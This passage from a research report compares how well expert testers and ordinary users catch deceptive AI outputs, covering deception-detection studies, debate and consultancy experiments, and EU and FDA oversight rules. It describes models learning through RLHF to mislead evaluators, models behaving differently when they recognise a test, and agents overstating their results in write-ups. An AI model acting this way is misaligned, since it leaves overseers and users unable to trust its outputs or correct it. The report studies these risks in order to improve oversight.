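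An expert who asks the right questions can do much better. In *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), one expert interviewed 33 people and judged every one correctly. Students who only watched the recordings were right 79% of the time. In a second experiment, five experts judged whether people had cheated and were right in 98% of 89 interviews. Students who watched 36 of those interviews were right 94% of the time. The experts' skill lay largely in getting informative answers, which students could then interpret almost as well from the recordings.

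These results are weak evidence of how often people will catch a deceptive AI. A chatbot's lack of a face or voice may not matter much, since Bond and DePaulo found that people judged honesty about as accurately from written transcripts as from recordings. But a tester can ask a chatbot the same question a hundred times, each time in a new conversation, which nobody can do with a human suspect.

The professionals in these studies also resemble trained evaluators more than domain experts. They had experience with liars but no special knowledge of what each person was talking about. A pharmacist who knows the right dose can reject a false one without noticing anything suspicious about how the chatbot phrased it. The professionals also had to decide on the spot, whereas Bond and DePaulo note that people outside the laboratory usually discover lies days, weeks or months later, through physical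 evidence or third parties. The research therefore gives reason to doubt that evaluators are especially good at recognizing deceptive text by how it reads, but this doubt doesn't extend to evaluators who can check the facts.

### People facing deceptive chatbots

Visitors to an Italian science festival were about as bad at spotting deceptive chatbots as people are at spotting human liars. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), the visitors questioned two AI agents about an invented incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One agent had instructions to tell the truth, and the other had permission to deceive. Players could ask each agent up to four questions and then had to decide which one to shut off.

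Players picked the deceptive agent in 56.6% of 415 completed games. This corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24 (√2 × z(share correct) for a choice between two options), the same as Bond and DePaulo's average for human lies. Players who used all eight questions did no better than average. Players who directly accused an agent were right 51% of the time, compared with 60% for the others, though that difference could be due to chance.

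Unlike many human liars, the deceptive agent left signs in how it wrote. It asked the player a question about three times as often as the truthful agent did, and it used hedging words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its replies, compared with the truthful agent's 17%. A simple statistical model that used these habits picked the right agent 75.6% of the time.

Teaching users these signs may not be enough. The statistical model was trained on games in which the researchers had labelled the deceptive agent, and players didn't have those labels. The signs may also be specific to GPT-4.1, the model behind both agents, or to its instructions. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), programs that had recognised deceptive text well in other datasets did little better than chance on a new one. An evaluator who has learned the signs of deception in one model may likewise have trouble recognising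 it in another.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested access more directly. In its third experiment, students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers chose which answer the chatbot argued for in each conversation. In the first four, it argued only for true answers with some students and only for false answers with others. Half of the students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the chatbot always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with about 95% confidence.

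| Chatbot's first four answers | Misled on the fifth, correct answers shown | Misled on the fifth, correct answers not shown |
|---|---|---|
| All false | 21% | 48% |
| All true | 67% | 38% |

Seeing the correct answers more than halved the share of students misled by a consistently deceptive chatbot. The researchers assigned students to conditions at random, so differences in skill are unlikely to explain the drop. Without the answers, the chatbot's record made no clear difference, since the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance.

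However, the same access made students more likely to believe the chatbot's false answer when they had already seen it give four true ones. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen.

Users can't tell whether a falsehood was deliberate just by learning the true answer. In the first experiment, students saw the correct answers and learned that one version of the chatbot had been wrong all four times. When asked why, they rated honest error and instructions to mislead as about equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale). Someone who could read the chatbot's instructions would have known at once which explanation was correct.

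Information about a chatbot's purpose can also protect people. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they were told that it was trying to persuade them. Persuasion isn't always deception, but the finding again concerns what people knew rather than how well they could interpret a message. A company can tell users about a purpose it gave the chatbot, but not about a tendency to deceive that it hasn't discovered.

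None of these experiments compared expert testers with ordinary users. Jones and colleagues tested psychology students, Candussio and colleagues tested festival visitors, and *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) reports on 15 untrained people who received security advice from an uncompromised chatbot and a compromised one. No published study appears to have compared testers and users on the same deceptive AI outputs with the same access. It is therefore unknown how much better testers would do than users if testers saw only what users see.

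### How training can favour errors that people miss

An AI can learn to deceive without anyone telling it to. Developers often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The developer wants correct answers but rewards answers that look correct to the raters. When the two differ, training favours answers that fool the raters. It can also produce sycophancy if raters prefer answers that agree with them.

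*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs. The researchers trained two versions of the first model, one with ratings of similar arguments and one with general chatbot ratings.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and ten students who knew the programming language well. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which, and earned more for correct judgements.

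| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the catch rate for programs fell from about 70% to 52%. Evaluators approved of the models' outputs more often, although the models had hardly become more accurate. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the programs from after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the drop wasn't due to laziness.

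The programming task shows how this can happen. The researchers had no large set of human ratings for programs, so they imitated their evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests. During training, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. After training, some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on those tests.

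An invented example shows that the catch rate can fall even if evaluators stay equally good at judging each kind of output:

| Invented example | Share before training | Share after training | Evaluators approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Obviously wrong outputs | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| Subtly wrong outputs | 10% | 40% | 70% |

The catch rate falls from 70% to 40% even though overall approval rises from 60% to 75%. A catch rate measured before training would therefore be out of date afterwards.

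Who rated the model's answers during training may also matter. If ordinary users did, the remaining errors will be ones that users tend to miss. Domain experts might still recognise many of them, so an expert test would make users' oversight look better than it is. If experts supplied the ratings, the remaining errors may get past both experts and users. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability, so this remains a prediction.

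The size of their effect is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic. The software had cut the passages so short that the model being trained usually couldn't have found the answer, and the model that scored its arguments did not receive the passage. When they fixed these problems in one version of the question task and used a newer model, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

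Wen's team replied that such cuts are common in training software. They had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Even so, the percentages in the table are a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. They are better evidence of what can happen when whoever gives the reward can't check the facts.

Some testers can look inside a model as well as at its outputs, but this doesn't guarantee that they will find deception. Wen and colleagues tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, but did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' own model. A method that catches deception planted for a test may therefore miss deception that arises during training.

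### When an agent reports on its own work

An AI agent often tells the user what it has done, and the user may have no other account of the work. Suppose testers ask an agent to invent a method for training AI models that works as well as one people have already found. After many experiments, the agent achieves a tenth of the human method's improvement, but it describes the result as a success in its write-up.

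These testers can spot the overstatement because they already know how much the human method improves on existing ones. A customer who asked an agent for a new method might have only the write-up to judge it by.

The judges in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also knew more than ordinary users, who normally give an agent a question because they don't yet have the answer. Agents tried to answer the research questions behind two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors, who had already done the research, rejected both attempts.

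A model can overstate its results without being deceptive. It may have misread them, or training may have favoured reports that sound successful. To find the cause, researchers would have to compare the write-up with the experiment's records and test whether the model still overstates its results when it has no reason to impress anyone. A user deciding whether to rely on the report mainly needs to know whether it is wrong. The records may be enough for that, but only if the user can understand them. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a clearer display of an agent's steps did not help people catch more wrong answers.

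### When a model recognises a test

Testers' skill and access may not be enough if a model behaves differently during a test. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Testers may judge everything they see correctly and still miss how the model behaves with users.

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never deceives anyone in those, but deceives people in 5% of all other conversations. In 1,000 test conversations, it will deceive the tester five times. A tester who catches 80% of deceptions will find four of them, and a perfect tester will find all five. If the model couldn't recognise any of the tests, it would deceive the tester 50 times, and the first tester would find 40. Making the tests more realistic would reveal far more deception than improving the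 tester.

The first tester's catch rate is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't reveal that the estimate of how often the model deceives people is ten times too low. The catch rate will also be misleading if the few deceptions that occur in tests are cruder than those in ordinary use.

Tests can also rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model deceives people in 2% of conversations and never recognises a test. It will deceive testers four times as often as the first model (2% against 0.5%), although it deceives users less than half as often. A developer who chose between them on test results would release the model that deceives users more.

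A model might recognise a study with parents as easily as one with pharmacists, so testing with ordinary users doesn't solve this problem by itself. Tests that closely resemble ordinary use should help, as should checks on real conversations after release. The company can look at the logs and compare thousands of conversations, while each user sees only their own conversations.

A model that behaves well in tests can also make people less careful. Testers who have checked a model's answers for weeks and found them true are in much the same position as the students who saw Jones and colleagues' chatbot give four true answers. Users who hear that the model passed its tests are in a similar position.

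## Can help bring lay judges up to expert level?

Ordinary users usually know less than expert testers and see less, but the right help might make up for some of that. *Scalable oversight* research looks for ways to help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided. It often uses sandwiching experiments, in which lay people answer questions with an AI's help and their answers are graded by experts or against an answer key. If a method brought lay people up to the experts' level, a company could build it into its product and expect users to catch about as many errors as experts do.

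### People with a chatbot

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) reported the first test of sandwiching. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that often got such questions wrong. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about a story of roughly 5,000 words, which the chatbot had in full but participants had only five minutes to look through. Participants could question the chatbot freely and restart the conversation to see whether it gave the same answer.

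| Share of right answers | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, depending on how researchers asked | 57–66% | 59–67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Using the chatbot closed about 55% of the gap between unaided people and experts on the exam questions, and 63% on the story questions. But the 90% expert score on the exam questions is only a guess at how a committee of specialists would do, and the "experts" on the stories were just people who had time to read them.

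Bowman and colleagues averaged the results of four participants per task, leaving out a fifth on each who had scored 84% on the exam questions or 89% on the stories without help. This fits the sandwiching design, but it removed the people whom the chatbot was most likely to hold back. Participants learned the right answer after each question, which users normally don't. On the exam questions, the chatbot raised their confidence (from 54% to 80%) more than their accuracy.

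### Knowing some answers and accepting the rest

Participants described several ways of cross-examining the chatbot, such as asking it for separate facts before the main question, or restarting the conversation and asking whether each option was true. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gain probably came partly from a simpler approach, in which people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest.

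Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from Bowman and colleagues' experiment and from a repeat of it by the same team. On the exam questions, participants who reached the right answer had sent the chatbot 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who reached a wrong one. In the repeat, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On the story questions, conversation length made no clear difference.

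This is indirect evidence, because hard questions would lead to longer conversations and more mistakes even if cross-examination helped. But the simple strategy could account for the whole gain on the exam questions. Suppose that people know a share k of the answers and guess among four options on the rest, and that the chatbot is right on a share m of the questions, whether or not people know the answer. Then

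people alone = k + (1 − k) / 4

people with the chatbot = k + (1 − k) × m

If people alone score 57.2%, k is about 43%. The chatbot also scored 57.2% when the researchers simply asked it each question, so the strategy would give 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. Participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, since the chatbot probably did worse on questions that people couldn't answer. Still, participants could have reached this score without exposing any of the chatbot's mistakes by questioning it.

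Under this strategy, people beat the chatbot by k × (1 − m), which is 18 points here. If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and people knew as much as before, they would beat it by only 2 points. If the chatbot also knew everything they knew, they would add nothing.

Users' knowledge of their own lives is an exception, because a better model won't have it either. Exam questions leave out this knowledge, so results based on them may understate what users can add.

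### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. Each AI has a reason to expose the other's false claims, so the method should favour the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge can question a single AI that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

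Consultancy is closer to how people use chatbots, since a user typically has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes this comparison. But researchers tell the consultant which answer to defend, while a chatbot normally gives the answer it rates best.

An experiment on debate needs debaters who know more than the judge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, created this gap artificially by letting only the debaters read a science fiction story, which was enough to make them experts on it. The judge saw only their arguments and short quotes from the story, which software marked as genuine. Without these, a judge could do little better than guess.

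The debaters were human, mostly from New York University's debating team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal key evidence that an opposing debater would have had every reason to quote.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 argued so poorly for wrong answers that judges chose the right answer 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant. A method that protects people from skilled deception may therefore show no benefit when it is tested against unskilled deception.

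In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the stories from the judges, but had their AI write 16 versions of each argument and keep the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and the two answers. People who can read the story score at least 89%, so debate brought the judges nearly to expert level. Letting the judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy.

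These judges, though, lacked access to the story more than they lacked skill, and a well-chosen quote could give them the part they needed. A parent who reads a genuine quote from a pharmacology textbook may still not understand what it means for a feverish child. Khan and colleagues also warn that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

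### Debate without a hidden story

Researchers at New York University tried to test debate with a real gap in skill. People who couldn't program had to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce, with one or two AIs arguing about it. The researchers dropped the project after two pilots with five judges. The AIs argued badly for wrong answers to easy questions, and on harder questions the AIs on both sides made too many mistakes. This doesn't count against debate, because the AIs couldn't mislead the judges and so there was nothing to protect them from. The models dated from 2024, and today's would probably argue much better.

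Judges may also start with strong opinions about the topic, which they wouldn't have about an obscure science fiction story. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The AIs could cite scientific sources.

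| Right answers, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Mainstream views | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptics | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |

Debate helped both groups about equally, while consultancy made the mainstream group worse. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, mainstream judges kept that answer only 40% of the time and sceptics 61%. People with sound general views were easier to talk out of a correct answer in this study, perhaps because they put more trust in anything that cites scientific evidence. In the published version, Rahman and colleagues add claims about climate change and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

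A more recent experiment gave the debaters no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of right answers rose from 41% to 58%. With a consultant instead of a debate, the share went from 51% to 49%.

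The improvement is real, but it started from below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which is too few to show that the final score of 58% is better than guessing. The consultancy group's final score was nine points lower, a difference that could also be due to chance. Judges did better in groups with weighted voting, where scores rose from 46% to 65%.

| | What gave the debaters their advantage | Judges before | After consultancy | After debate |
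|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | They had read the story | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | They had read the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | They had scientific sources | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | They knew more about the subject | 41–51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate outperformed consultancy in all four studies, but it brought judges close to expert level only when the experts' advantage was having read a short story. The studies also differ in their judges, AIs and questions, so the table doesn't prove that the type of advantage explains the results.

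In all these experiments, the debaters could argue largely as they liked. Under the stricter original proposal for debate, the judge would only have to settle one small part of the argument to decide the whole. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines the looser version.

### Does the help beat simply accepting the AI's answer?

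Someone who accepts every answer is right as often as the AI is, without spending any time on checking. A method that makes people less accurate than this has not improved their answers, however much better they do than they would alone. If each question has two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other, so

accuracy = a × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − a) × catch rate

where a is the share of the AI's answers that are right. Accepting everything gives a false alarm rate and a catch rate of zero, so accuracy is just a.

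In the first of their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people answer four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question a chatbot that had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it beforehand. Their accuracy rose from 55% alone to 71% with the chatbot, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all of its earlier answers.

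Each participant faced one question that the chatbot had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a catch rate of 38%. Given their overall accuracy, they must have rejected about 18% of the chatbot's right answers. The 38% overstates how well participants caught errors, because in 20 of those 72 cases the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 cases, participants found contradictions in its answers or worked out the right answer from what it told them, so questioning exposed only about a fifth of the chatbot's errors.

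The judges in Rahman and colleagues' consultancies performed almost identically. Going by the published counts, they rejected 37% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones. Their accuracy of 60% was still well above the roughly 50% they would have scored by always agreeing with the consultant, which was wrong about half the time. The table applies the rates from Recchia and colleagues' experiment, and those of the invented expert from the beginning of this report, to AIs of different quality.

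| AI's answers that are right | Accept everything | Catch rate 38%, false alarms 18% | Invented expert: catch rate 80%, false alarms 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 85% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% | 88% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 90% |

When the AI is right 95% of the time, even the expert does worse than someone who accepts everything, unless the expert becomes much more reluctant to object.

Accepting every answer is hard to beat on accuracy, but it catches no errors. In 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 95% of the time, the expert would stop 40 of the 50 wrong ones but also reject 95 sound ones. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a needless rejection, as it surely would with a child's medicine.

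In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, half of the participants read arguments for both answers, much like a short debate, before they questioned the chatbot. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the researchers found no clear overall benefit. The participants who read the arguments did better than the others when the chatbot was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

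The second experiment gave its participants, 106 freelancers, far more time and better sources. For each of 48 questions, each freelancer saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it.

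People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research than before, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who confirms one claim in an answer may become surer of the conclusion, even though the mistake is elsewhere. Online sources may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so even careful research could lead people to the wrong answer. Offering some participants $15 for each right answer did not get rid of the problem.

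Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answers lowered people's scores, but there is no sign that it raised them.

These experiments tested only simple kinds of help, and experts thought only about 40% of the points on GPT-4's lists were likely to be useful. Recchia and colleagues say their results show little about scalable oversight in general. But they knew of no published test in which human judges did better with a scalable oversight method than with a modern AI that chose its own answer and argued for it.

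That is a much harder baseline for debate to beat than ordinary consultancy. In Khan and colleagues' study, an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. A person who accepted such an AI's honest answer would have beaten the 88% that people achieved with debate. The case for debate therefore depends on the risk that an AI will argue for an answer because it is persuasive rather than right, as Wen and colleagues' models learned to do.

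### When the judge is a weaker AI model

Many studies of scalable oversight include no lay people. Their "non-expert" is a weaker AI model that judges stronger ones. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, for example, uses models as "stand-ins for human judges". In disagreement resolution, a method from 2026, two models work together to find the exact point on which they differ, instead of each trying to win. The judges, all of them models, were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

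Experiments with models as judges are cheap and directly relevant to companies that use weaker models to supervise stronger ones. But they are poor evidence about users, because people and models respond differently to the same help. In Khan and colleagues' study, consultancy raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the models' by only 6. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate improved people's judgements but had mixed effects on models. GPT-5.2 rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance.

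These two models also began at about 85% on questions that people got right less than half the time. A model can be weaker than the debaters and still have far more knowledge than a layperson. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate beats consultancy when the judge model is above a certain level of ability. We can't tell from this result whether a given user is above that level.

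Giving a model a human persona doesn't solve the problem. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these models were right up to 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. Each model matched the verdict of the person it imitated in only 66% of debates, while models without a persona did so in 68%. Two judges with accuracies of 78.5% and 70.1% would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were unrelated. Someone who used these models to predict users' judgements would have overestimated the users' accuracy and learned little about which claims would mislead them.

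### Paid judges and ordinary users

The human judges in these studies also differ from typical users. Michael and colleagues' judges were experienced student debaters and members of the research team, and a leaderboard ranked them by score. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their decisions best. Bowman and colleagues' participants earned at least $20 an hour and sent the researchers pages of comments. Ordinary chatbot users have not been trained this way or screened for carelessness.

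The judges also had time. They spent about seven minutes on each question in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, 20 in their second, and 11 in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Khan and colleagues' judges read debates of up to 900 words to choose between two answers. A parent with a feverish child is unlikely to read that much to check a dose, and a programmer who approves commands all day certainly won't do it for each one.

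Even paid judges don't always use the help they have. The non-programmers in the New York University pilots had a search engine next to the arguments, but on average they visited less than one website per session.

Judges in debates and consultancies know that someone is, or may well be, arguing for a wrong answer. Users of a chatbot that is nearly always right have much less reason to be suspicious. The experiments also gave judges two answers to choose between, but a user usually sees only one, so the product would have to generate a serious alternative before a debate could start.

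On the other hand, a debate could use what users know about their own circumstances. If one of the AIs pointed out that the dose depends on the child's weight, the parent would know what to check. None of the experiments tested this, because the judges had no personal connection to the questions.

Help might also make users better without narrowing the gap between them and experts. The experiments compared lay judges with an answer key or with estimates of how experts do unaided, not with experts who had the same help. Debate might help a pharmacist as much as a parent. Both would then catch more errors, but the pharmacist would still be as far ahead.

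## Testing ordinary users directly: what rules ask and what a study needs

A company can test ordinary users to find out how many errors they will catch. It cannot yet predict this from expert tests or with better tools. Makers of medical devices already test users in a similar way, but most rules about AI are written on the assumption that a trained person is watching.

### Whom the rules assume is watching

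The EU's AI Act divides oversight between the *provider*, which develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name, and the *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses it. Under *Article 14* (European Commission, text as amended up to 27 July 2026), the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act names. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications. One practical difficulty is that the provider can warn overseers about the bias, but the deployer sets their daily caseload. Warnings may also have little effect. The medical students who prescribed drugs for invented patients had instructions to double-check the alerts, and most still followed the wrong ones.

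The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The parent with the paracetamol has no such overseer, because the definition of a deployer, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The provider's duties still apply if the system is high-risk, but Article 14 describes overseers as people "to whom human oversight is assigned", and nobody has assigned oversight to the parent.

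The European Commission's *Article 9* requires providers of high-risk systems to consider what knowledge, experience and training they can expect users to have when deciding how to reduce risks. Providers must also test the system before release, against measures and thresholds they set in advance, but testing in real-world conditions is optional. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but neither article specifies what share of errors they must catch or who should take part in a test of their oversight.

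Article 14 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each person independently caught 40% of false matches, the two together would catch 1 − 0.6², or 64%. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same false matches.

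These duties don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

US law relies on a similar assumption about doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this exemption:

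- The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It is intended to let that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

The last condition concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so a developer doesn't always have to show that doctors actually review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA asks for usability tests only "in some cases". The agency does take automation bias into account, and it does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a doctor would have too little time to check the advice.

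Software that gives patients or their carers recommendations remains a device, however well it explains the reasons for them. The law therefore treats professionals and lay people differently, as the evidence on expertise suggests it should. But this doesn't guarantee that anyone will test the software with patients, because the FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for some software it considers low-risk. For general-purpose AI, Bengio and colleagues report that most risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices compulsory.

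### What 15 users can show

The FDA's guidance on human factors comes closest to requiring tests with ordinary users. If a mistake in using a device could cause serious harm, people like its future users try out the final design before the maker sells it, usually in simulated conditions. The 2016 edition recommended at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, and counted professionals and lay people as distinct groups. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2026. Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the new edition does not fundamentally change what the FDA expects of these tests.

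Under the 2016 edition, makers could not use their own employees as participants, except in rare cases where all users are employees. Participants could get training only if real users would, and some time had to pass between the training and the test. They could not think aloud during the test, because people don't do this in ordinary use. A test of an AI product with the company's own red-teamers would break several of these rules.

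Fifteen people are enough to find common problems. If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen participants has it is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁵:

| Share of users with the problem | Chance that it appears among 15 people | People needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |

The FDA's figure of 15 comes from an experiment in which 60 people used the same software. Samples of 15 people found an average of 97% of the known problems, and at least 90% every time. Samples of five found an average of 86%, but one found only 55%. The agency warns that results will vary with the product, and that a test needs more participants if the problem is subtle or the users are highly skilled. A test with experts can therefore easily miss a problem that many ordinary users would have.

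Fifteen people are far too few to measure a catch rate. If six of them catch a planted error, the observed rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%. The FDA intends these tests to find which part of the design caused a mistake, so that the maker can change it, rather than to measure how often mistakes happen.

If participants make serious mistakes and the maker responds by adding a warning to the manual or giving users more training, it must provide new evidence that the change works. AI companies could apply the same standard to notices that a chatbot can make mistakes.

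Warnings don't always help, even when people understand them. In one of the FDA's invented examples, several people skip the disinfectant wipe before pricking a finger for a blood test. They have read the warning and know about the risk of infection, but say "that's just not how I do it". The FDA would accept the remaining risk because a better design probably wouldn't change people's habits and the benefits of the blood test outweigh the risk.

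Makers don't have to send the FDA a user test for every new product or change. In May 2026, the agency published final guidance on when it wants to see one. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that a maker may be able to leave the test out if the design is simple, has a history of safe use or already has adequate safeguards. Lenz adds that FDA reviewers tend to expect the results anyway.

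An example in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation for manufacturers, shows a weakness of this approach for AI. A company improves the algorithm in software that detects growths in the gut, but doesn't change what doctors see on the screen. For the human-factors part of its application, the company needs to submit only a short statement that the change doesn't affect how people use the software.

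That makes sense for mistakes such as pressing the wrong button, but a new algorithm also makes different errors. Doctors may have learned which of the old version's marks to ignore, and the new version's errors may be rarer and harder to spot. Doctors could then catch a smaller share of errors even though the screen looks the same.

### When the safeguard is a confirmation prompt

AI companies also treat users' decisions as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, a safety document for an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, lists "confirmation prompts before critical actions" alongside refusals of high-risk tasks and active monitoring. The risks it describes include mistakes that are hard to reverse and hidden website instructions that mislead the agent.

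A confirmation prompt prevents harm only if the agent asks and the user then refuses:

share of harmful actions stopped = share the agent asks about × share of those the user refuses

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 professional testers, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, confirmation prompts would stop about 12% of harmful actions if the agent asked before 90% of them, and 13.6% if it asked before all of them. If the agent asked before 90% and users refused half of those, the prompts would stop 45%. How reliably an agent asks for confirmation is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the prompts give.

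Companies rarely publish a catch rate for confirmation prompts. Anthropic published one from its experiment, but Claude Code had long relied on such prompts by then. A company that counts confirmation as a safeguard should report who took part in its tests, how rare the harmful actions were, and how often participants refused both harmful and harmless actions.

Makers of medical devices face a similar problem. In another of the FDA's examples, a user enters new settings but doesn't know to confirm them, which could lead to the wrong treatment and serious injury or death. The proposed solution is to add an alert and then test with users whether it works.

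### A study with both groups

To compare expert testers with ordinary users directly, researchers would have to give both groups the same errors, flattery and false reports under the same conditions, and then observe the users in everyday life. For an assistant that answers questions about children's medicines and can order them, for example, they could recruit pediatric pharmacists, trained evaluators and parents.

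Within each group, they would randomly assign people to one of two conditions. In the *test condition*, participants know that their job is to find faults, half of the outputs are faulty, and they can open the assistant's log and a reference book. In the *use condition*, they have a task of their own, one output in 100 is faulty, and they see only what the product normally shows. The results for pharmacists and parents might look like this:

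| Invented catch rates | Test condition | Use condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 80% | 50% |
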